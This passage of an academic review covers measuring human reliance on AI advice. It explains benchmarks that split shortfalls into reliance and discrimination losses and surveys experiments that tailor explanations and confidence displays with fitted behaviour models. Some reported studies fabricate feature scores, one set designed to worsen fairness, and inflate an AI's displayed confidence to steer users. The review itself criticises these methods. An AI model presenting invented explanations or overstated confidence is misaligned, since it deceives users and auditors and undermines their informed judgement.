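A person overrelies if their γ is above the ideal decision-maker's and underrelies if it is below. This definition uses the person's overall rate, whereas the overreliance and underreliance rates used so far count individual mistakes.

### One hundred disagreements

Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 cases with two possible labels. The AI is right in 60 of them, so the person is right in the other 40. A visible cue separates these two groups fairly well.

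| | Cases | AI right | Own answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue present | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Cue absent | 40 | 10 | 30 |

Always following the AI gives 60 correct decisions, which is the baseline. Someone who follows the AI only when the cue is present gets 50 + 30 = 80 right, which is the benchmark, so Δ = 80 − 60 = 20. Someone who ignores the cue and follows the AI in a random 60% of cases gets 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40 = 52 right. These two people both have the ideal reliance level of 0.60, but their scores differ by 28.

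To separate the rate from the choice of cases, Guo and colleagues add a third score, Rₘ(γ), the best that anyone could do while following the AI at the person's own rate. If B is the person's actual score, the shortfall has two parts:

reliance loss = (R − Rₘ(γ)) / Δ

discrimination loss = (Rₘ(γ) − B) / Δ

At a rate of 0.80, for example, the best policy is to follow the AI in all 60 cases with the cue and in 20 of the others, which gives 50 + 5 + 15 = 70 correct decisions.

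| Behaviour | γ | Score B | Best score at that rate | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the cue | 0.60 | 80 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Follows a random 60% | 0.60 | 52 | 80 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Follows a random 80% | 0.80 | 56 | 70 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Always follows | 1.00 | 60 | 60 | 1.0 | 0 |

The third row shows a contradiction that Guo and colleagues find in the usual analysis. This person does worse than the AI alone, which suggests underreliance, but 32 of their 44 mistakes come from accepting wrong advice, which suggests overreliance. Their main problem is that they can't tell which advice is wrong.

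Even the person who uses the cue perfectly accepts 10 of the 40 wrong recommendations and rejects 10 of the 60 right ones. By the usual definitions, they have an overreliance rate of 0.25 and an underreliance rate of 0.17, although nobody with the same information could do better.

However, the split attributes the whole loss in the last row to reliance, even though always following the AI is the best policy for someone who can't read the cue. If we persuaded that person to follow the AI only 60% of the time, without teaching them the cue, their reliance loss would fall to zero but their score would drop from 60 to 52. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that an intervention aimed at one loss will probably affect the other.

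An analyst can also calculate B from a fitted behaviour model by averaging the payoffs of accepting and rejecting, weighted by their predicted probabilities. The estimated losses are then only as accurate as the model's predictions.

### Earlier experiments measured against the benchmark

Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the law-school questions from that experiment and found that people did follow the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would, but that this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the shortfall was discrimination loss, and no type of explanation significantly reduced either this loss or the loss from over-reliance. People using the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but achieved only a small part of the possible gain.

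In Lai and Tan's study of hotel reviews, the benchmark was only slightly higher than the AI's score alone. The AI was so much more accurate than people that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from people's opinions, which made the task a poor test of whether people and AI can do better together.

The third reanalysis concerns a 2021 experiment by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton on predicting re-arrest. They found no clear difference in accuracy between people who answered before seeing the AI's advice and people who saw it immediately. Guo and colleagues found that those who answered first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss, a difference that comparing accuracy alone can miss.

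These estimates depend on how the analyst calculates the benchmark. If every case is unique, a simple calculation assumes the ideal decision-maker could have known each outcome. In the example above, that would give a benchmark of 100 instead of 80 and count bad luck as poor discrimination. Guo and colleagues used this upper bound for their main results, then grouped similar cases to get a lower bound and reached the same conclusions.

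For the law-school questions, their set-up also draws the person's "own answer" from the distribution of people's answers to the same question. The person may have had a different answer in mind, which would change the measured reliance level and therefore how the shortfall is split between the two losses.

### Why an ideal reasoner does not need the explanation

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, apply the same benchmark to explanations. They prove that an explanation calculated from the case and the prediction can't improve the score of an ideal reasoner who already has both. By Bayes' rule,

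P(y | x, yᵐ, e) = P(y | x, yᵐ) · P(e | x, yᵐ, y) / P(e | x, yᵐ)

Once x and yᵐ are fixed, the explanation method produces the same e whatever the correct answer is. The two probabilities of e are therefore both 1 and cancel out. This leaves the probability of each answer, and so the best decision, unchanged. LIME's random sampling makes no difference, because it does not depend on y.

If x contains everything the AI used, the same argument applies to the recommendation, and the ideal reasoner doesn't need the AI. The argument fails if the AI uses facts that aren't on the screen. For example, a bar for a hidden credit score would give even an ideal reasoner new information.

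Real people can still benefit from the explanation, because they can't extract everything that x contains. Suppose the cue in the example is that several bars, rather than one long bar, support the recommendation. An ideal reasoner can work this out from x and yᵐ, and gets 80 decisions right with or without the chart. A person who can't work it out might follow a random 60% of the advice and get 52 right. If the chart makes the cue visible and the person knows what it means, they get 80 right, 28 more than without it.

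But if the person thinks one long bar means the recommendation is reliable, they will follow the AI in the wrong 40 cases and get only 10 + 10 = 20 right. That is 32 fewer correct decisions than they would make without the chart.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman describe two kinds of people whom explanations could help. Some perceive the facts imprecisely. Someone assessing a patient for diabetes might overlook a high blood glucose reading or wrongly believe that it matters little, and a long bar for glucose in the explanation could correct either mistake. Others know the relevant probabilities but choose carelessly. They can save effort by checking whether the bars fit their own understanding and, if so, deferring to the AI. A person who knows nothing about how the facts or the AI's predictions relate to the outcome can't benefit in either way. They would need an explanation that gives direct information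 about the outcome, such as how likely the AI is to be right.

### Potential value and actual value

Because the explanation adds nothing for an ideal reasoner, Guo, Ustun and Hullman measure its potential by what a person could gain from using the case better. They define three quantities:

- The theoretic value is the ideal reasoner's score with the case, minus their score when they must give the same answer every time. It depends on the task, not on the explanation.
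- The human-complementary value is the ideal reasoner's score with the case, minus their score when they know only what people decided without the explanation. It measures what those decisions have left unused.
- The behavioural value is people's actual score with the explanation, minus their score without it.

The behavioural value can be negative. In Bauer and colleagues' investment game, it was −5.6 percentage points.

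In Lai and Tan's study of hotel reviews, heatmaps of the words that had influenced the AI raised people's accuracy by 10 points over the prediction alone (95% interval 7 to 13). But heatmaps that highlighted random words raised it by 7 points (3 to 10). Much of the gain therefore probably didn't depend on which words the AI had used. People may have become more accurate because the heatmaps led them to accept more predictions from an accurate AI.

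For Bansal and colleagues' product reviews, the behavioural value was between −2 and +1 points for every type of explanation. Guo, Ustun and Hullman say that their method would have predicted this, because most of the explanations contained almost no information about the correct answer beyond what people's decisions already reflected. This claim is weaker than it sounds, because they made it after the results were known and they also argue that an explanation with little information of its own can still help people use the information in the case.

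In a related experiment, *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations designed around what people miss. The researchers asked 421 people to estimate house prices alone and then with an AI. One AI used two facts that the researchers had disguised as "Feature X" and "Feature Y", so that participants could make little use of them. People's average error fell by 5.96 percentage points when they saw only this AI's prediction, and by 5.88 points when they also saw ordinary SHAP values. It fell by 6.94 points when the display also highlighted the features that gave the AI information missing from people's own estimates.

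A second AI was about equally accurate but used only the facts people could interpret. Its highlighted version reduced the error by 5.31 points, less than the average of 5.96 across all of that AI's displays. So the highlights seem to have helped only when the AI used facts that people could not interpret. However, the researchers built this gap in people's knowledge into the task, and they describe the experiment as a proof of concept.

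### Nobody has the benchmark's knowledge

No real person knows how every combination of facts and advice relates to the outcome, so a large shortfall from the best possible use of the information might show only that the standard is impossible to meet. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) lists as a limitation that its method measures what an ideal decision-maker could gain.

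Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, reply that the benchmark is a fixed standard for measuring deviations, not a prediction of how people behave. They add that anyone who rejects it should defend another standard just as carefully. This answers the objection that the benchmark misdescribes people, but it doesn't justify blaming people for falling short of it.

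Hullman and colleagues also argue that researchers can call people's decisions biased only if they gave participants enough information to work out the best decision. Of 39 studies that drew conclusions about flaws in people's AI-assisted decisions, only 10 gave participants enough information in at least one condition. Where it is impractical to convey all the relevant probabilities, Hullman and colleagues would calculate the benchmark for a rational person who knows only what participants were told or shown.

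In the example of 100 disagreements, suppose participants know that the AI is more accurate than they are but have had no chance to learn what the cue means. A rational person who knew only this would always follow the AI and get 60 right. Someone who gets 52 right falls 28 short of the 80 possible with knowledge of the cue, but only 8 of those 28 reflect poor use of what they knew. The other 20 require knowledge of the cue, which better instructions or practice with feedback could provide.

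Hullman and colleagues also classify mistakes by the step where they occur. People can start with the wrong expectations, misread the display, revise their beliefs badly, or choose badly given what they believe. A weight fitted to final decisions combines the effects of all four mistakes, and separating them usually requires extra questions, such as one that asks for a probability before the decision.

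### What the benchmark adds to an interaction effect

The benchmark gives the largest possible interaction between showing an explanation and the AI being right. Someone who follows a random 60% of the advice accepts right and wrong recommendations equally often, so their discrimination, measured as a difference in log-odds, is 0. Someone who uses the cue accepts 50 of 60 right recommendations and 10 of 40 wrong ones, a difference of 2.71. An explanation that revealed the cue could therefore produce an interaction of up to 2.71, and an estimate of 0.5 would be less than a fifth of that. If nothing on the screen separated right advice from wrong, the largest possible interaction would be 0, and a null result would not be evidence about the quality of the explanation.

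The benchmark can also show that people respond to something they should ignore. In Mishra and colleagues' used-car experiment, participants accepted the AI's advice more often when they saw that its two assessments agreed, although the AI was right just as often when the assessments disagreed. Unless the listing gave a reason for doubt, an ideal decision-maker would have accepted the advice in both cases.

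Acceptance rose by 9.2 percentage points for right advice and by 12.5 for wrong advice. Because the AI was right 75% of the time, this misreading still increased the share of correct decisions on those listings by about 0.75 × 9.2 − 0.25 × 12.5 = 3.8 points. Participants had been accepting too little advice, and under all four displays they would have done better by always accepting it. Judged by an interaction term alone, the response to agreement would count as a failure to tell right advice from wrong, but it moved people's payoffs closer to the baseline.

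## Testing a fitted model on changed explanations and new people

A behaviour model that predicts held-out choices well can still be wrong about what people would do if the display changed. In the linear example from the section on estimation, a weight of 0.85 on education and a weight of 9.4 on its bar gave identical predictions. Suppose a designer reverses the bar, from +0.09 to −0.09, for someone whose education is one standard deviation above the mean. The model with the weight on education still gives "above $50,000" a probability of 0.70, but the model with the weight on the bar now gives 0.30. Only the choices of people who see the reversed bar could show which model is right.

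The test is harder still if the designer picks the explanation with the highest predicted success, because that choice favours explanations whose effect the model overestimates. Suppose 100 candidate explanations would each lead 70% of people to the right answer, and the model's predictions are right on average but have random errors of about 5 percentage points. The highest prediction will probably be about 83%, but the explanation will still lead only 70% of people to the right answer.

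*Should I stay or should I show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) treats showing someone extra information as a causal intervention and sets out the data needed to estimate its effect. For every kind of case, some people must have seen the information and others not, and who saw it must be as good as random. An explanation nobody has seen can't meet the first condition, so any prediction about it depends on the model's formula being right. The paper's user studies also suggest that people follow advice less when a system provides it automatically than when they ask for it. A model fitted to one way of delivering information may therefore fail for another.

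### New participants, chosen explanations

Li and Yin ran this harder test on their four tasks. They took the network fitted to earlier participants' choices and used it to select new scores for each case. They then recruited new people, who each judged 15 cases. Everyone saw the AI's real recommendations with SHAP scores, LIME scores or the selected scores.

The researchers designed one set of scores to improve decisions. The correct answer isn't available when a system is in real use, so they aimed for the answer of a statistical method that combines the AI's recommendation with people's independent judgement. In their tests, this combined answer was generally more accurate than either the AI or people alone. The scores were meant to encourage people to accept the AI's recommendation when it matched the combined answer and reject it when it didn't.

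| Task | People with SHAP | People with LIME | People with chosen scores | Accuracy with chosen scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 86 | 65 | 77 | Significantly higher |
| Reoffending | 89 | 71 | 84 | Significantly higher |
| Biased text | 60 | 59 | 69 | Significantly higher |
| Toxic text | 88 | 85 | 46 | No significant difference |

Li and Yin suggest that the toxicity task left little room for improvement, because people with SHAP or LIME were already right more than 80% of the time. The toxicity task also had the smallest group with chosen scores.

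These comparisons are less reliable than those in a fully randomized experiment. The researchers recruited the people who saw the chosen scores separately and seem to have compared them with SHAP and LIME groups from an earlier round. Their regressions adjust for differences such as age and education, but also for trust in the AI, which participants reported after seeing the explanations. If the explanations changed that trust, adjusting for it could distort the estimated effect of the explanations. Even so, a significant gain in three of the four tasks is unlikely to be due to chance.

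Another set of scores was meant to make decisions less fair between groups, such as men and women in the income task. Li and Yin measured unfairness by how far the groups' rates of false positives and false negatives differed. The gap in false positives was significantly larger than with SHAP and LIME for income and reoffending, and the gap in false negatives was significantly larger for biased text. For toxic text, the larger gap in false positives was significant only at the 10% level. Three of the eight comparisons were significant at the 5% level, which is more than chance would usually produce, but the effect was far from uniform.

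Participants also rated the explanations on qualities such as usefulness, transparency and fit with their own reasoning. Ratings of the chosen scores did not differ significantly from those of SHAP and LIME, whether the aim was helpful or harmful. These results suggest that a satisfaction survey would not have revealed the harmful version. Li and Yin go further and conclude that people generally fail to notice anything wrong, but the survey did not ask whether the scores looked altered, and each participant saw only one kind of explanation, so they had nothing to compare it with.

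### What the results say about the model

The experiments show that the network had learned something about which way a change in the scores pushes people, which could not be seen from its accuracy on held-out choices. But Li and Yin compare groups of people with each other, not with the acceptance rates the network predicted, so we can't tell whether it got the size of the effect right. We also learn little about mental processes, because a network can learn that certain patterns of bars go with rejection without representing why people reject.

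A simpler rule for choosing the bars might have worked too. The study could have tested this by showing another group one-sided bars when the combined answer agreed with the AI and evenly balanced bars when it didn't. If that group had done equally well, the fitted network would have added nothing.

The chosen scores depended on the combined answer, so they also contained a hint about it, which SHAP and LIME scores lack. Some of the gain in accuracy may have come from this hint, and a designer could instead show the combined answer openly.

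A chosen explanation may also no longer describe the AI accurately. Li and Yin chose the scores without access to the AI, requiring only that their sum have the same sign as the recommendation. The married executive's SHAP scores sum to +0.45, but a chosen set could sum to +0.02, or give his occupation a negative score even though it raised the AI's output.

### Whether to tailor explanations

The argument for tailoring is that it led to better decisions, which many explanations are meant to support. Its defenders can also argue that there is no single true explanation to preserve, because ordinary explanations also depend on arbitrary choices, as the weak agreement between attribution methods shows.

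This second argument supports choosing between honest methods, but not making up scores. People use explanations for more than the immediate decision. A loan applicant may want to challenge a refusal, and an auditor may want to know whether the AI relied on gender. False scores would mislead both, even if the decision was right. They could also leave lasting false beliefs, since the property professionals in Bauer and colleagues' study applied what they had learned from explanations to a different market. Whoever controls the behaviour model also chooses what it is used to achieve. Li and Yin themselves call for protecting the interaction data these models need and teaching people how to interpret explanations.

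Guo and colleagues offer a more defensible approach. Their measure of an explanation's potential value starts from the information people leave unused when they decide on their own. They suggest running a pilot without explanations, then selecting the explanations that contain the most of this unused information. A behaviour model could similarly be used to choose between unaltered SHAP and LIME scores. These would probably influence people less than invented scores, but they would all come from methods that others could check.

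### Showing more confidence than the AI has

Vodrahalli and colleagues used their two-stage model of advice-taking to change only the AI's displayed confidence. If L is the log-odds of the AI's confidence in its answer, the display showed

displayed confidence = σ(αL + β)

With α = 1 and β = 0, the confidence doesn't change. If β is raised to 1, a confidence of 0.60 appears as 0.80 and 0.90 appears as 0.96, but the recommended answer stays the same. The researchers chose the α and β that led to the best final answers in their fitted model. The chosen β was large, so even advice barely better than a guess was shown with fairly high confidence.

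They predicted from simulations that the change would raise accuracy by 1.9 percentage points and the share of changed answers by 9.1 points. They then tested it on 50 new people in the United States for each of the four tasks, randomly assigning each person to the original or altered confidence. Accuracy improved on nearly all tasks, but the share of answers that people changed rose by an average of only 3.3%.

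Using the same α and β, the researchers also tested 50 people in the United Kingdom on each of two tasks. Accuracy rose by 8.5 points for dating paintings and 1.7 points for recognising cities, and the share of changed answers rose by 14.3 points overall. The gain in accuracy was significant for the two countries combined (p = 0.009). The model therefore predicted the direction of the response in both countries, but it overestimated the increase in changed answers among Americans and underestimated it among the British. The participants were new, but the researchers had used the same questions to fit the model.

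Most of the benefit probably came from people following good advice more often. The advice on paintings was right 90% of the time, while people alone were right 64%, so almost anything that made them more willing to follow it would have helped. If the advice had been worse than people's own judgement, the same display would have done harm. The display also hides the AI's uncertainty, which is a useful signal that people should rely on themselves.

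Participants got no feedback on individual questions, so they had little chance to discover that the AI was overconfident. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that the display can mislead users and say the method is not suitable for practical use.

### A new task with written explanations

In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) criticise Li and Yin's approach for steering people towards a chosen response without helping them understand the case. Like Li and Yin, they use a behaviour model to choose explanations, but their explanations are written tips on what to look for when judging whether a person or an AI wrote a short text.

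The model was fitted to 21,263 decisions by 2,452 unpaid volunteers. It correctly predicted 71.0% of decisions about texts that were not used to fit it. Always predicting "human", the volunteers' most common answer, would have been right about 60% of the time.

Shu and colleagues compare the model's 71.0% accuracy with a ceiling of 72.9%, which they calculated by predicting the majority answer for each pair of text and explanation. But each pair had only about four decisions, and groups that small often lean one way by chance, so the same calculation would have given about 69% even if people had tossed coins. If a model can predict 71% of decisions, the calculation should give about 75% or more. The reported ceiling is lower than that, so it is unclear how close the model comes to the limit.

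The more important test was a randomized experiment with new explanations. Shu and colleagues trained a language model to write tips that the behaviour model predicted would lead people to the right answer. People who saw these tips were right an estimated 63.7% of the time, 8 to 12 percentage points more than those who saw explanations from the comparison methods. One of those methods rewarded the language model for classifying the texts correctly itself, and another rewarded it for writing explanations that an AI judge preferred. This is better evidence for the value of a behaviour model than a comparison with SHAP and LIME, because some of the rival explanations also came from models trained towards a specific goal.

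But this doesn't show that people understood the texts better. Language models are good at this task, so a tip such as "look for formulaic phrasing" could reveal the model's own answer. The training would reward such hints, and people might simply follow them.

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have fitted a model to lay people and then tested it on professionals. Bauer and colleagues studied property professionals, but fitted their regression to those professionals' own answers. Doctors or loan officers may know things about a case that aren't on the screen and have more reliable opinions of their own, so a model fitted to lay people could easily overstate how much weight these professionals give the AI. Vodrahalli and colleagues give clinical decisions as an example of what they did not test.

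### Groups that behave differently

Even among lay people, one set of weights may hide several kinds of behaviour. *Passing the Buck to AI* (2025) cites earlier research in which reliance varied with demographics and personality. *Mix and Match* looks for such differences without using personal traits. It reanalyses data from the loan study, the diabetes study and Vodrahalli and colleagues' income task, treating each dataset as a mixture of two or three types of decision process. Each type has its own weights on the facts, a perceived penalty β for mistakes and a sensitivity δ to differences in value. The types describe individual decisions, so the same person can use one type of process on one case and another on the next.

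If c is the merged probability that the AI is right, and utilities work as in the loan models, the log-odds of accepting are δ(1 + β)(2c − 1). The published estimates then imply these probabilities of acceptance:

| Task and type | Share of decisions | δ(1 + β) | Accepts if c = 0.4 | Accepts if c = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, type 1 | 29% | 4.7 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Loans, type 2 | 38% | 7.2 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
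| Loans, type 3 | 33% | 12.0 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Diabetes, type 1 | 26% | 4.4 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Diabetes, type 2 | 74% | 9.1 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| Income, type 1 | 13% | 2.9 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Income, type 2 | 87% | 8.5 | 0.15 | 0.85 |

Type 1 is better described as less responsive to the evidence, because it accepts more often when c is below 0.5 and less often when c is above 0.5. The researchers describe it as more trusting, based on the cases where c is below 0.5. With these utilities, only the product δ(1 + β) affects choices, so the data can't separate the two parameters or show that types with a higher perceived penalty are also more sensitive, as the researchers report.

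The mixture had a lower (better) negative log-likelihood than every other model on all three datasets. On the loans, for example, it scored 0.491 against 0.515 for logistic regression. Its scores on the income data need checking, because the paper reports an accuracy of 0.805 and an F1 score of 0.913, and a model with that accuracy can't have an F1 score above 0.892.

The test set was a random fifth of the decisions in each dataset, so it didn't test whether the types carry over to new people or tasks. The number of types and their parameters differed between tasks, which suggests the types may not carry over. The researchers attribute this to the nature of each task, but the procedures also differed, because people in the income task answered before they saw the advice.

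For loans and diabetes, the researchers did test a change of conditions by using the weights inferred from AI-assisted decisions to predict the answers of people who had worked without AI. The predictions were about as accurate as those of a model trained on unaided answers, and more accurate when few unaided answers were available for training.

Differences like these matter when a designer tailors a display to the average person. A change that raises accuracy by 6 points for 74% of decisions and lowers it by 10 points for the rest still raises average accuracy by 1.8 points.

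### Language models in place of participants

Testing new displays on people is slow and expensive, so researchers have tried using language models as stand-ins for participants. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) compares the models' answers with results from Rel-A.I., a 2025 study by Zhou and others. In that study, 50 people saw the beginning of an AI's answer and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up. The questions covered five subject areas, and the AI sounded certain, fairly sure or unsure, giving 15 reliance rates. Four of these rates show the pattern.

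| Subject and wording | People | Mistral Small | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, certain | 90% | 43% | 55% |
| Mathematics, unsure | 15% | 14% | 1% |
| Law, certain | 83% | 33% | 2% |
| Law, unsure | 7% | 7% | 0% |

Both models relied more on confident answers, as people did, but the effect was much too small. This test measured the probability of choosing between two options. Mistral Small came closest of the four models, but its rates were still off by an average of 22.5 percentage points.

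The model's predictions of the differences between subjects were also off by an average of 8.3 points. Wang and Hu estimate that repeating the study with another 50 people would give an average error of 3.5 points, and that assuming no differences between subjects would give 4.6. Assuming that the subject has no effect on reliance would therefore have been more accurate than using the model to predict the effect.

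Giving the simulated participants varied personalities did not solve the problem. In a separate test with smaller models, it reduced one model's average error in reliance rates from 37.8 to 20.0 points but increased its error in the differences between subjects from 10.3 to 17.2.

The comparison covers one study with few participants, and Wang and Hu had only its published averages. They tested models with up to 72 billion parameters, none at the frontier, and the displays had no feature attributions. More capable models might do better, but their answers would still need to be checked against people's. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) acknowledges that language models' answers match people's in a range of experiments, but reports that different models can give substantially different answers.

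Unlike Wang and Hu, Jackson, Manning and colleagues (2026) fitted their model to human choices in *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI*. They gave a language model numerical ratings for traits such as trust and risk aversion, and adjusted the ratings until the model's choices resembled those of real people. The ratings fitted to individuals could also predict behaviour in economic games not used in the fitting, which had different rules and available actions. Models of AI reliance need this kind of transfer, but the games did not test how people respond to an AI's recommendations or explanations.
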